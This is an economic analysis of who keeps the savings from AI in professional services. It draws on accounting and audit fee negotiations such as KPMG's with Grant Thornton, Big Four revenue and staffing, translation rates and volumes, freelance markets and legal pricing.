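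So far Pilot seems to have kept more of its savings than it has passed on. Sacra describes Pilot as a premium service and estimates its gross margin at 60%. On a $499 fee, that implies about $200 in delivery costs, compared with $335 to $375 at an ordinary bookkeeper charging the same. At a 30% margin, Pilot could charge about $285. But the extra margin also has to pay for the engineers who build the software. And not all of the saving comes from automation, because Pilot's bookkeepers work in Nashville, where pay is lower than in California.

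Low prices from this kind of company have not always lasted. Bench raised $100 million and won nearly 40,000 customers by combining bookkeepers with software. It abruptly shut its platform in December 2024, after 13 years of trying to automate the work. ScaleFactor, which had also raised $100 million, closed several years earlier. Forbes alleged that it had passed off the work of bookkeepers in the Philippines as AI.

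The computing cost of AI bookkeeping depends heavily on the model. In Mercor's test, which had a limit of $50 a task, Claude Fable 5 used an average of $32.36 of computing per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 used $5.25 and scored within four points of it. Those amounts equal roughly 80 and 13 minutes of a clerk's median wage. If a month's close contained 16 tasks that hard, the computing would cost about $84 with Muse Spark and $518 with Claude, and the second figure is more than Pilot's starting fee. Most entries in a real close are far easier, so it would make sense for a firm to use the more expensive model only for the few hard ones.

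### Owners who keep their own books

Most new customers for a cheaper service would be businesses that now do the work themselves. In Sacra's *Pete Belknap, ex-engineering manager at Pilot, on gross margin in software-enabled services*, Belknap says startup founders tend to keep their own books until it takes too much time, and then the job often becomes a third of an employee's work. A third of a clerk's median pay is about $1,400 a month. A company at that stage would already save money at $499, so a price cut to $380 might not change its decision.

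Smaller businesses whose owners do the books would hire a bookkeeper only at a lower price. An owner who spends three hours a month on the books and values that time at $75 an hour would pay up to $225 a month to hand them off. Cutting a $500 fee by a quarter only brings it down to $375. A $150 service would be cheap enough, but it would have to omit human review or limit it to a few minutes, and the owner could probably buy the same AI directly for less. Customer counts for a service like Bench don't show how many small owners would stop doing their own books, because they combine first-time buyers with those who left another bookkeeper.

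Some demand may not depend on lower fees. One of Pilot's founders says that three in four accounting firms turn away clients because they lack staff (Gaetano, 2026, *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant*). That figure may be too high, since Pilot sells a remedy for the shortage. The AI users in Choi and Xie's survey didn't have significantly more clients than other accountants, but three weeks is a short time to observe firms taking on new clients.

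## Who keeps the savings: fee negotiations in 2025 and 2026

Faster accounting doesn't save a fixed-fee client money until the accountant offers a lower price or the client negotiates one. Accountants and clients mostly agree on fees in private, so few cases are on record. In the best-documented one, the client was itself an audit firm.

### KPMG bargains with its auditor

Grant Thornton UK audits the accounts of KPMG International, the UK-based body that coordinates KPMG's national firms. In 2025 KPMG told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor unless the fee fell significantly, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. Michaela Peisger, a long-time audit partner who had just become KPMG International's chief financial officer, led the talks.

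KPMG also made two arguments that did not depend on AI, that its books were not especially complicated and that Grant Thornton should be able to work faster after auditing them for several years.

Accounts filed at Companies House, the UK's company register, show that KPMG paid $416,000 for its 2024 audit and $357,000 for its 2025 audit, a cut of 14%. KPMG would have paid in sterling, and the pound was on average about 3% stronger in 2025 than in 2024, so the cut in sterling was probably nearer 17%.

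Grant Thornton would not discuss the negotiation, but said its fees reflect the cost of its people and the technology that supports them, and may change as those costs do. KPMG said that AI can create efficiencies but is also expensive to develop and run, and that AI's biggest effect on audits will probably be better quality.

In most workplace experiments, AI raised productivity by 15–30%, which would cut audit hours by 13–23%. If Grant Thornton's costs fell by that much, the 14% discount passed between three-fifths and all of the saving to KPMG. But the simple books and the auditor's experience may explain part of the discount, and nobody outside the talks knows how much. Clients can also win bigger cuts by ordinary bargaining. The company in FERF's survey that cut its fee by 25–30% used a competitive review, and FERF attributes the cut to the back-and-forth with bidders, not AI.

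KPMG was also an unusual client. Unlike most finance chiefs, Peisger knew from experience how many hours an audit takes. The fee was less than a twentieth of what the median S&P 500 company pays, so the case is weak evidence about the audit of a large bank. It may still encourage other companies to ask for lower fees, but the story came out in early 2026, when most 2025 audit fees were already agreed. Any effect would first appear in fees for 2026 audits, which US companies will mostly publish in 2027.

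### Fees are still rising

Tax fees rose fastest in 2026 and audit fees slowest. According to CPA Trendlines' *Tax Prep Billing Rates Lift Busy Season 2026* (2026), the annual rise in billing rates for tax preparation and planning was 10.8% in April, compared with 4.5% for the average accounting fee, while rates for most other services were flattening. Oliver, in *AI Does Two Years of Bookkeeping in Four Hours*, quotes other CPA Trendlines figures that show rises of nearly 8% for tax, over 6% for advice and 2.3% for audit.

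Billing rates can rise faster than clients' bills if each return takes fewer hours. H&R Block's average charge for an assisted return rose only 3.8% in the same season.

Ignition, which sells practice-management software, surveyed 219 US firms that use it. Accounting Today's *Firms plan to raise fees in 2026* reports that 80% planned to raise prices in 2026. Over a third planned a 5% rise and 30% planned 10%. Most of the typical price ranges in the survey hadn't changed since 2024, so firms may plan bigger increases than they make. Accounting Today reports that 40% of firms gave rising costs as their main reason, but the figure is 49% in Ignition's summary on the website of the New York State Society of CPAs.

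The investment bank William Blair surveyed accounting executives for a February 2026 report. Fewer than a third expected AI to push rates down, and the bank saw little evidence that it was doing so. The bank writes for people who invest in such firms, and executives have an incentive to reassure them. But official price figures for 2025 were largely consistent with this finding, so it is probably right for the period it covers.

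Growth in accounting firms' client fees has slowed. Between the 2022 and 2024 financial years, it fell from 11.3% to 8.1% in the Rosenberg survey and from 8.9% to 6.4% in the AICPA survey, according to CPA Trendlines' *The Index Gives Accounting Firms a Monthly Read on Demand Pressure*. Growth fell in all seven size bands and all four regions of the AICPA survey.

After adjusting for inflation, growth rose between 2022 and 2024, from about 3% to 5% on the Rosenberg figures and from about 1% to 3% on the AICPA's. US consumer prices rose about 8% in 2022 and 3% in 2024, so the slowdown in nominal growth isn't evidence of early fee pressure.

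Partners and new recruits gained over those two years. Profit per partner, before partners' own pay, rose 11.9% to $252,663, according to The Trusted Professional, and the median starting salary for recruits with a bachelor's degree rose nearly 11% to $60,834. Consumer prices and the median hourly rate both rose about 7%. Clients therefore paid about the same real price for an hour, so the extra profit came from more work per partner or lower costs.

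In Britain, fee changes vary more with the size of the client. The FRC reports that total audit fees at FTSE 350 companies rose 3% in 2024, after rising 14% the year before. The FRC's *SME Audit Market Study* (2026) found that the average audit fee for small and medium-sized companies fell 4.5% to £21,200.

| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US billing rates, tax preparation and planning (CPA Trendlines) | Year to April 2026 | +10.8% |
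| US average tax and accounting fee (CPA Trendlines) | Year to April 2026 | +4.5% |
| US audit prices (Oliver, quoting CPA Trendlines) | One year | +2.3% |
| Total FTSE 350 audit fees (FRC) | 2023 to 2024 | +3% |
| Average UK audit fee, small and medium-sized companies (FRC) | 2023 to 2024 | −4.5% |
| KPMG International's audit (The Irish Times) | 2024 to 2025 | −14% |

AI is an unlikely cause of the fall in fees at smaller companies. The FRC found that small audit firms often lack the money and technical knowledge to adopt new technology. The number of these audits rose by 17% in a year, while the UK's six largest audit firms did a fifth fewer of them. If the added clients were smaller and the auditors replacing the largest firms were cheaper, the average fee would fall even if no company got a discount. Still, more than 2,600 firms compete for this work, so this is the part of the audit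 market where firms would find it hardest to keep a saving.

### How firms hold on to the gain

The simplest way for firms to keep the savings is to stop billing by the hour. Only 3% of the firms in Ignition's survey charge hourly for tax preparation. In a year, the share billing hourly fell from over 20% to 10% for outsourced finance chiefs and from 20% to 17% for tax planning. According to William Blair, firms that rely more on fixed fees tend to see their margins improve more with AI.

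Large firms are adding "managed services" contracts, under which they run part of a client's back office, such as payroll or tax filing, for several years. Based on the firms' growth goals, these contracts could bring in a fifth of consulting revenue at some of the Big Four within a few years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026). None of the four discloses its current revenue from them. In City AM's *Cuts, struggles and breakups*, the consulting analyst Tom Rodenhauser says the contracts appeal to firms because controlling the process lets them change how they charge and "get paid on outcomes".

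Suppose a client signs for five years at $1 million a year, and the work costs the firm $800,000 a year. If AI cuts that cost to $500,000 from the third year, the firm keeps an extra $900,000 before the contract comes up for renewal. The firm also carries the risk that AI saves less than it had hoped.

Some firms combine pricing methods. Krishnan Chandrasekhar, who leads PwC's US tax practice, told Bloomberg Government that time-based pricing may suit the early brainstorming on a project. Once the team has found an option worth a known amount to the client, PwC may propose a share of that amount as its fee.

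Firms that still bill by the hour can add a charge for technology. In the earlier example of a tax report whose bill drops from $3,400 to $1,700, a $500 technology charge would raise the bill to $2,200, leaving the client with 71% of the saving. Such a charge is easy to defend while AI tools are expensive, but it gets harder as they become cheaper or as clients buy the same ones.

A firm can also charge its usual fee and deliver more. KPMG's Rob Fisher points out that AI agents let a team examine entire datasets instead of samples. Ash Khanna of General Assembly, which trains professional services staff, recommends using automation to finish sooner, because a client may pay the old price for a faster answer. The client gains depth or speed, but the firm chooses the benefit, and a client that wanted the same report for less money is no better off.

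Oliver, a CPA and podcaster, argues that fees should hold even when AI shortens the work. He used an AI agent to catch up two years of a client's books in four hours, a job that used to take days. The agent coded 2,200 transactions from nine bank accounts and got six wrong. He says clients were always paying for correct numbers and advice on what to do next, not for data entry.

A value-based fee, though, holds only until another accountant with the same tool charges less. Oliver partly concedes this when he warns that firms billing bookkeeping by the hour will see their price fall with the hours. His argument is stronger for advice from someone who knows the client's business, because a rival can't copy that as easily.

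Joanna Wells, a pricing consultant, makes the same distinction in an article by Anders for CPA Australia's magazine. She expects the market to force down fees for repeatable work and sees no reason to charge less for judgement. But moving into advice may not protect firms as much as they hope. Thomson Reuters puts profit margins on advisory work at 20–24%, below the 28% on individual tax returns. The share of firms offering advisory services also rose from 83% to 93% in a single year, according to *AI Won't Kill Accounting, But It May Destroy the Business Model* (Harrison, 2026), so firms that move into advice will still compete with most of their old rivals.

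A few accountants want to pass the savings on to clients voluntarily. Steven de la Fe (2026), in *If AI Cut the Hours, What Are Clients Actually Paying For?*, argues that firms should do so openly and disclose what they use AI for. (He is not the RSM partner Sergio de la Fe.) A firm might do this to win trust, but clients who are told how much time AI saves will also know how large a discount to ask for.

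### What a client needs to win a discount

A client that shops around will pay its current auditor no more than the best rival bid plus the cost of changing firms. If a rival would bid $350,000 and changing firms would cost the client $50,000 in staff time, the current auditor can charge up to $400,000 and keep the work.

If AI cuts every firm's cost by $60,000 and the rival still wants a $20,000 profit, the rival bids $290,000. The current auditor then has to lower its fee from $400,000 to $340,000, so the client gets the entire saving even though switching auditors is as much trouble as ever. If only the current auditor has the AI, the rival still bids $350,000 and the client gets none of the saving. Switching costs explain why the original fee was so high, but competition determines how much of a new saving the client gets. With only one or two rivals, a bidder might raise its profit to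 $50,000 and bid $320,000, which would leave the client with half the saving.

Large companies often have very few other audit firms to invite to a tender. Nearly all FTSE 350 audit fees go to the Big Four, and one of them is usually the current auditor. The FRC warns that companies narrow their choice further by buying other services from audit firms, since independence rules can then keep those firms from bidding. A small company has hundreds of possible auditors but much less to gain. A 14% cut would save about £3,000 on a £21,200 fee, and the finance director's time running a tender could easily cost that much. The same percentage would save $1.1 million on the median S&P 500 audit. KPMG International was well placed between the two, with enough money at stake to make seeking a lower fee worthwhile and simple books that many firms could audit.

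The client also has to know that there is a saving. Angela Hecimovic, who studies audit technology at the University of Sydney, doubts that clients understand where their auditors use AI. She told Anders that some auditors think deeper insight might justify a higher fee, while others are more hesitant. If clients can see that an audit takes less labour, she expects them to start asking for money back.

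Clients can more easily ask for lower fees when firms advertise their efficiency gains from AI. Grant Thornton UK's head of digital audit wrote in December that audit work was becoming "faster" and "smarter". Dan Priest, PwC's AI leader, said in 2025 that clients had heard the firm talk about its efficiency gains and wanted a share, and that PwC could pass some on where appropriate. Sue Horlin, who leads PwC Australia's audit practice, said that services aren't cheaper, because AI is quite expensive. *AI driving firms, clients to revisit pricing models*, in Accounting Today, reports both Priest's and Horlin's remarks.

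Accounting Today also reports a General Assembly survey of 258 leaders at large consulting, accounting and law firms. Clients had questioned the pricing model at only 35% of the accounting firms, but 73% said they were changing how they talk about price. General Assembly sells AI training, so it benefits if firms feel pressure to change.

The shortage of staff helps firms resist fee cuts. KPMG's $59,000 discount equals about 350 hours at the median US rate of $170 an hour. A firm that is turning clients away could sell those hours to someone else, so it can let a demanding client leave. A firm with idle staff earns nothing from the time AI saves, and would do better to accept almost any fee that covers its remaining costs. Clients' bargaining power should therefore grow if demand weakens or when the larger accounting classes now at university start work.

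Clients with long contracts can ask for price cuts in advance. A clause that lowers the price by 5% a year, a type long used in outsourcing, would save a client about $475,000 over five years on a contract that starts at $1 million a year. The client wouldn't have to prove how many hours the firm saved, but both sides would have to guess how fast AI will improve. A client worried about guessing too low can sign for a shorter term.

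A client's last resort is to do the work in-house. This threat is strongest in consulting, where no law requires an outside firm. Marketplace's *companies are reconsidering how much they want to spend on consulting* (2025) described companies trying to solve problems themselves when AI agents were less capable than they are now. By August 2026, companies were pressing Accenture and the Big Four for savings, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). A company can take over only the preparation for an audit.

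### Revenue and jobs at the Big Four

If clients were already winning large discounts, the biggest firms' revenue should show it. Deloitte's revenue rose to $74.5 billion in the year to May 2026. Its growth at constant exchange rates slowed from 4.8% to 3.8% (Business Quarter, *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift*, 2026). PwC's revenue grew 3.5% on the same basis in the year to June, to $60.2 billion (Bramwell, *PwC Global Revenue Exceeds $60 Billion in FY 2026*, 2026). EY's grew 7% in dollars, to $57 billion (Bramwell, *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026*, 2026). Exchange rates added about two points to Deloitte's and PwC's dollar growth, so EY's growth at constant rates was probably near 5%. KPMG's financial year does not end until September.

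Growth in these years was small after inflation, but AI discounts are only one possible reason. PwC's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose 0.7%. The Irish Times' *PwC revenue growth trails Deloitte and EY* (2026) links this to the war in Iran and a slowdown in work for the Saudi government. If the region brings in a little over a third of PwC's revenue, the rest of the firm grew by about 5%. Clients everywhere can ask for an AI discount, so slow growth in one region points to weak local demand.

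Consulting had been slowing for other reasons too. An analyst told Marketplace in June 2025 that the pandemic boom in spending had been "abnormal", and the US government was cutting its contracts. The FRC reports that in the UK, EY's income from non-audit work fell 5% in 2024, while Deloitte's and KPMG's didn't grow. That was early for AI to have had much effect.

The evidence of AI's effect is strongest in technology consulting, where Deloitte's growth slowed sharply. Business Quarter says AI is changing both what clients want and how consultants deliver it. Even in this field, AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Harrison interpreted the nearly 20% one-day fall in Accenture's shares in June 2026 as a sign that clients no longer want to pay by the hour, but Accenture pointed to delayed deals and paused federal spending. Its AI bookings grew 53% in the same quarter.

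Job numbers are harder to interpret because firms are also moving work abroad. In the formula P = w/A, offshoring lowers w, hourly pay, while AI raises A, the work done per hour. Either can reduce the price and the number of junior staff in London or New York, but only AI reduces the total hours needed for each audit or return. A firm's worldwide headcount is therefore a better guide to AI's effect than its headcount in one country.

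In July 2026 KPMG and Deloitte were offering UK staff redundancy terms above the legal minimum to cut headcount (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Revealed*). The Big Four have also trimmed campus recruiting in the United States. In a survey by the software company Karbon, cited by Accounting Today, 20% of accounting leaders said they had started to outsource junior roles, redesign their organisations around AI and use AI to fill junior roles. That answer combines the three changes, so it can't show how many jobs were lost to each.

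None of the firms in General Assembly's survey said they were cutting staff because of AI. Two-thirds of the accounting firms planned to keep headcount flat while AI raised their output, and 12% planned to hire. If AI raises output per worker by 15% over a few years, a firm with flat headcount has to sell 15% more work to keep everyone busy. After inflation, Deloitte and PwC are growing far more slowly than that would require. Unless demand picks up, either the time savings are smaller than firms advertise or some of those headcount plans will have to change.

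## Translation and legal services: two comparisons

KPMG won a discount from its auditor, but it still had to buy an audit. Most people who buy translations could do without them. In most countries anyone may sell translations, few documents need a translator's signature, and free software produces versions that many readers find good enough. Legal services are closer to audit because only a licensed lawyer may represent someone else in court, although people may represent themselves. If licences and easy substitutes matter as much as the accounting cases suggest, AI should have lowered prices early in translation and much less in law.

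### Paid to correct the machine

Many clients hire freelance translators through agencies, and many agencies no longer pay people to translate from scratch. They run the text through software and pay a freelancer to correct the result, a practice called machine translation post-editing. The examples in the table come from the Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) and from *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) that draws on interviews with four translators.

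| Work | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech TV subtitles, per minute of video | $5 | $1.50 | −70% |
| Legal, financial and academic texts, per word | – | – | About −50% |
| Written translation in China, per 1,000 characters | 350–500 yuan | 150–200 yuan | About −60% |
| Interpreting at meetings in China, per day | 3,500 yuan | Up to 8,000 yuan | Up to +129% |

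The third row overstates the fall, because the earlier rate was for top-end work in 2017 and the recent one is a general rate. Two of the four Chinese translators still get 200 to 250 yuan from direct clients. The pandemic and foreign companies' retreat from China also reduced demand. At the bottom of the market, though, jobs now pay 30 to 40 yuan.

Interpreting is live, spoken translation. The higher day rate comes from one company owner who specialises in medical meetings. Nobody can correct a mistake afterwards in a live negotiation, and some clients insist on secrecy. AI subtitles have still taken some of the cheaper interpreting work.

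Rates for written work have probably fallen by more than the time it takes. If correcting a draft took the Czech subtitler half as long as translating, a 70% cut in the rate would leave him earning 40% less an hour. Translators told the Financial Times that thorough checking is exhausting because they have to compare two texts at once, and one called it two or three times harder than translating. Such a fall in rates matches the earlier calculation for inelastic demand, in which the price fell by more than the time saving because pay fell too.

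Agencies can cut rates this fast because they run the software themselves and know how much of the work it has done before they make an offer, whereas an audit client has to guess. The agency also decides how much of the saving to pass on, and neither article reports what the final clients pay. The best clue to those prices is an older article, Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, which Slow Boring also ran in 2023. It reported that translation by machine and human together was about 40% cheaper than before, and that customers had responded by translating more. They would have had to order two-thirds more words to spend as much as before.

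Even if low pay drives good translators out, the shortage does little to raise rates, because translators don't need a licence and many people are willing to correct a machine's draft. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, a 2025 chapter, mentions claims of a shortage in subtitling and reports of translators leaving, though it treats the reports of departures as anecdotal. According to the Financial Times, less experienced people are replacing those who refuse post-editing work. A licensing requirement would slow that replacement.

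### More words, fewer paid ones

The volume of translation has grown sharply. The European Commission says its translation software, eTranslation, delivered 890 million pages in 2025, up from 19 million in 2017. The Commission's own translation department produced about 2.5 million pages in 2025, according to its *Key figures for 2025*. The software delivers roughly that many in a day.

Even growth on this scale can be too little for translators, because total spending on translation can still fall. Suppose a raw machine page costs a thousandth as much as a translator's page, and that the Commission and its users would otherwise have bought only the 2.5 million pages. Total pages then rose 357-fold in response to a 1,000-fold price cut, which implies an elasticity of about 0.85 and a fall in spending. The cost ratio is a guess. The elasticity of the Commission's own demand is lower still,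 because the total includes pages for outside users. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) reports nearly 125,000 registered users outside the EU institutions.

The European Commission's translators keep their work because every language version of an EU law has the same legal force, and law-making accounts for 57% of what they translate. They may start from the output of translation software, but nobody publishes it as law without checking it.

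Canada's federal government offers a cleaner test, because its Translation Bureau serves other departments that can use other providers. The Bureau's translators and contractors handled about 325 million words in the year to March 2025, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025*, and about 253 million the year after, a drop of 22%. In June 2025 the Bureau launched GCtranslate, an AI tool for public servants. The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* reports that the tool had produced about 380 million words by the end of June 2026.

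The government translated nearly twice as many words as before, while paid translation shrank by 72 million words. The machine produced more than five words for every word of work the translators lost. Departments would probably never have sent most of this text to the Bureau, although public servants may already have been pasting some of it into free websites.

An election reduced demand in 2025, but the government had already allowed for that when it forecast a fall of only 2.4%. ElliotLakeToday, a local news site, quotes an official document that lists other causes of the longer decline, including free online tools and an increase in the Translation Bureau's own rates. The Bureau's price for a human translator therefore rose while volume fell. The Bureau plans to cut 339 jobs over five years, nearly a quarter of its workforce, by not replacing people who leave, according to *Canadian government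 undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), a statement from CAPE, the translators' union.

Translators' job losses began long before language models. Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. To check that the app caused the difference, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts use of the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. The shortfall came to about 28,000 jobs by 2023, according to a summary for Convoco, a foundation.

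According to the same summary, machine translation helped the US translation industry grow from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a 10% increase, while consumer prices rose 18%. Unless the figures already allow for inflation, the industry shrank by about 6% in real terms while people translated far more than ever.

Language models made things worse for translators. The Financial Times calculates that their share of US jobs is almost 20% below its peak, and that their typical pay is now consistently below the average for all workers for the first time. Those figures exclude freelancers, who have probably fared worse.

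China is a partial exception. Its translation workforce still grew by 0.9% in a year, to about 6.9 million, according to an industry report quoted in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily article. Chinese firms now deliver nearly 30% of jobs with no human involvement and another 40% by post-editing machine translations. The industry's output fell in 2025, but part of the business moved to technology companies that sell AI translation, which the official count leaves out.

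### Freelance markets after ChatGPT

Demand on freelance websites can change quickly because clients hire for one job at a time. New translation projects on the main sites fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to an Oxford index cited by the Financial Times.

Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people do in ChatGPT with the work clients post on Upwork, a large freelance site. They sorted both into 63 categories of work and divided each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. Categories with a ratio above 1 usually lost share on Upwork, and those with a ratio below 1 usually gained share. Content writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall.

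The pattern held for 43 of the 63 categories, or 68%, which is a real but loose tendency, since chance alone would give about half. Accounting and bookkeeping fell from about 3.96% of postings in the first half of 2025 to 3.80% in the first half of 2026, a much smaller decline than writing's. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both like to show that AI and freelancers can prosper together, but they warn that their comparison can't prove substitution.

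An earlier study is better designed to measure cause. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, took freelancers' full work histories from a large site and matched 1,138 translators with the same number of similar freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT could hardly affect. They compared how the two groups' work changed between the six months before November 2022 and the first ten months of 2023. Relative to the comparison group, translators got 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less. Web developers, matched in the same way, got 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more.

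The direction of the earnings change and the fall in job counts are both more reliable than the earnings percentages. The average translator in the data had fewer than one job every two months, so most monthly earnings were zero. The study uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have adjusted those months in some way, and the size of the result depends on how they did it.

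Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which better AI both lowers a freelancer's costs and takes away clients. Let a be the most any client would pay for a job, c the freelancer's cost of doing it and n the number of freelancers. With a straight-line demand curve, the standard result for this kind of competition is that each freelancer's profit is proportional to

((a − c) / (n + 1))²

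Suppose the top price a is $100 and the cost c is $40. A first version of AI lowers the cost to $25 and the top price to $95, so the gap widens from $60 to $70 and profit rises by 36%. A better version lowers the cost to $20, but it also lets many clients do the job themselves, so the top price drops to $75. The gap narrows to $55 and profit falls by 38%. After the point where profit starts to fall, each improvement in AI lowers it further. Translation had passed that point by 2023, but web development had not.

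When the researchers added eleven more kinds of work and a second shock, the release of GPT-4, some markets went from gains to losses and none went the other way. Web development may since have made the same shift. Its share of Upwork's postings fell by almost two percentage points in the year to the first half of 2026, the largest fall of any category, but mobile development's share rose by slightly more, so some of the work may only have changed category.

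*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites one study in which demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs, and another in which postings for easily automated writing and coding work fell 21% relative to more manual work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes translators whose earnings fell although their prices changed little. On freelance sites, then, the first effect was fewer jobs, while agencies with a steady flow of work cut rates.

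Translation came under pressure early because translators do not need a licence, a fluent reader can judge whether the gist is right, contracts are short, and payment by the word makes a lower price easy to quote. Human translators keep the work where a court or government agency still requires a qualified translator's approval. Simple bookkeeping shares most of these features, but a client may not notice a mistake in the books until the tax office does.

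### Law: three ways to respond to cheaper expertise

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) examines how clients of US legal services can respond to AI. Individuals can represent themselves, and companies can hire their own lawyers or move work from expensive outside firms to cheaper ones. The study combines federal court records, census data on lawyers' jobs, spending statistics, and surveys of law firms' rates and hours. All three researchers work for micro1, which produces some of the legal AI tests they cite, but the economic findings don't depend on those tests.

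The first part of the model covers a person with a legal claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $8,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person without one spends $3,000 worth of effort on drafting and wins 30% of the time. People then do best to represent themselves on claims worth between $10,000 and about $16,700, hire a lawyer for larger claims, and drop smaller ones. If AI halves the drafting effort, the range for self-representation widens to between $5,000 and about $21,700. Some of the people newly representing themselves would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and the rest would have dropped their claims.

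Between 2005 and 2022, the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. It reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Zhang and colleagues compared other litigants with prisoners, who mostly file without lawyers and have little access to chatbots, in 89 court districts. Self-representation among the other litigants rose 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The self-represented share of civil rights suits, which take a lot of drafting, rose from 26% to 38%.

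Lawyers didn't obviously lose this business. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides grew 21% between 2022 and 2025, and households' real spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend. Most of that excess had appeared by 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused that part. Simple tax returns moved to software, which is a closer substitute for a preparer than self-representation is for a lawyer. TurboTax users expect the same refund a preparer would get them, but going without a lawyer considerably reduces a litigant's chance of winning.

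For companies, the choice between hiring and buying depends on volume. If a company needs q hours of one kind of work a year, it should hire when

q > F / (p − c)

where F is the fixed yearly cost of an in-house team, p the outside price per hour and c the inside cost per hour. With F at $300,000, p at $600 and c at $200, the threshold is 750 hours. If AI lowers the inside cost to $150 but outside firms cut their price to $450, the threshold rises to 1,000 hours and hiring becomes *less* attractive.

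Little legal work has moved in-house. In-house lawyers made up 22.8% of lawyers employed by private organisations in 2010, 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI still can't finish enough complex legal work unaided to replace outside counsel. That obstacle may not last, since the best system fully completed about 7% of the tasks on one demanding test in May 2026 and a quarter in October.

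### Why a premium firm can lose work and raise its rate

The study's main theoretical result concerns clients who keep buying from outside. A premium firm competes with a cheaper rival for two kinds of work. On flexible matters the client allows AI and cares a lot about price. On restricted matters the client forbids AI, perhaps because the case is too valuable or too secret, and cares less about price. The firm charges one rate for both. If it doesn't use AI itself, its most profitable rate is

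p = m + 1/λ

where m is the cost of an hour and λ is the fraction of its work that an extra dollar on the rate would drive away, averaged over the work it has.

Suppose an hour costs the premium firm $500, and each $10 increase in its rate loses it about 2% of its restricted work and 5% of its flexible work. The firm sells 1,000 hours of each, so the average loss is 3.5% per $10, λ is 0.0035, and the best rate is about $786. Then the rival adopts AI and improves enough to take half the flexible work at any given rate. The premium firm's remaining work is mostly restricted, so λ falls and its best rate rises to about $847, at which it sells about 1,250 hours instead of 2,000.

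| Premium firm | Before | After the rival improves |
|---|---|---|
| Best hourly rate | $786 | $847 |
| Restricted hours | 1,000 | 885 |
| Flexible hours | 1,000 | 368 |
| Profit | $571,000 | $435,000 |

Economists call this selection, because the clients who leave are the price-sensitive ones, as when tax preparers' bargain hunters moved to software. The firm's rate rises 8%, but its profit falls 24%. A client who saw only the firm's rates would conclude that AI had made lawyers more expensive, although much of the work had gone to cheaper providers.

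Zhang and colleagues' result requires the two groups to differ in price sensitivity, and it holds the premium firm's own use of AI fixed. If that firm adopts AI too, its costs fall and it wins back work from flexible clients, and both changes pull the rate down. The result also depends on the model's exponential demand curves, under which each extra dollar changes a group's demand by the same percentage. With the straight-line demand used earlier for the one-firm town, the premium firm's best rate would fall as the rival improved, then jump once the firm gave up on flexible clients altogether.

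If the firm bills flexible work at a lower rate, losing some of that work also raises the firm's average rate, even if no prices change. Tax preparers' average fee rises in the same way when clients with simple returns leave.

### Law firms' rates and clients' discounts

The hundred highest-earning US law firms, known as the Am Law 100, increased their revenue by 13% in 2025. At the 50 of them whose hours Thomson Reuters tracks, billable hours rose 0.1%. Rates at the Am Law 100 rose about 9%, against 7.3% across a wider group of firms, and consumer prices rose by less than 3%, so law got considerably more expensive in real terms. (Rates and hours together explain only about nine of the 13 points of revenue growth. The revenue figure also includes offices abroad and fees that firms don't charge by the hour.)

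Cheaper law firms grew faster by volume, and midsize firms' hours rose about 5% in the second half of 2025. Standard rates exceed $1,000 an hour in the top group and are roughly $600 elsewhere, so a company that moves a routine contract to a midsize firm saves about 40% even without a discount. Among 41 firms with published finances, those that lawyers rated best at using AI earned $1.3 million per lawyer, while the lowest-rated group earned $1.6 million. One would expect this if firms that compete for price-sensitive work have more reason to adopt AI.

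This is consistent with selection but doesn't prove it. Companies were moving work to cheaper firms well before generative AI, and the published averages don't distinguish higher prices for the same work from a shift toward higher-priced work. Hours in tax and patent work, where AI scores relatively well, were already falling by 2022.

Clients who do want a share of the saving have got little so far. Birjandi, an economist at a law firm, and Zadeh, an executive at an AI governance consultancy, cite a 2025 survey in which every law firm said AI had affected its pricing strategy but only a third had changed how they charge. They also report that law firms' net income, most of which goes to partners, rose 17% in 2024. Employment at law firms was 4% above its earlier trend that year. Licensing keeps outsiders from undercutting lawyers in court, but reputation seems to explain the top rates better,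 since cheaper firms are licensed too.

### An event study in under an hour

A standard job for economic consultants, who work for both sides in lawsuits, is the event study, which measures how far a company's share price moved on a piece of news beyond what the overall market's movement would predict. Investors who sue for fraud use it to show that a lie cost them money. According to Birjandi and Zadeh, a junior analyst used to need two to four days to collect the prices, run the model and make the tables, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can now do the same work in under an hour.

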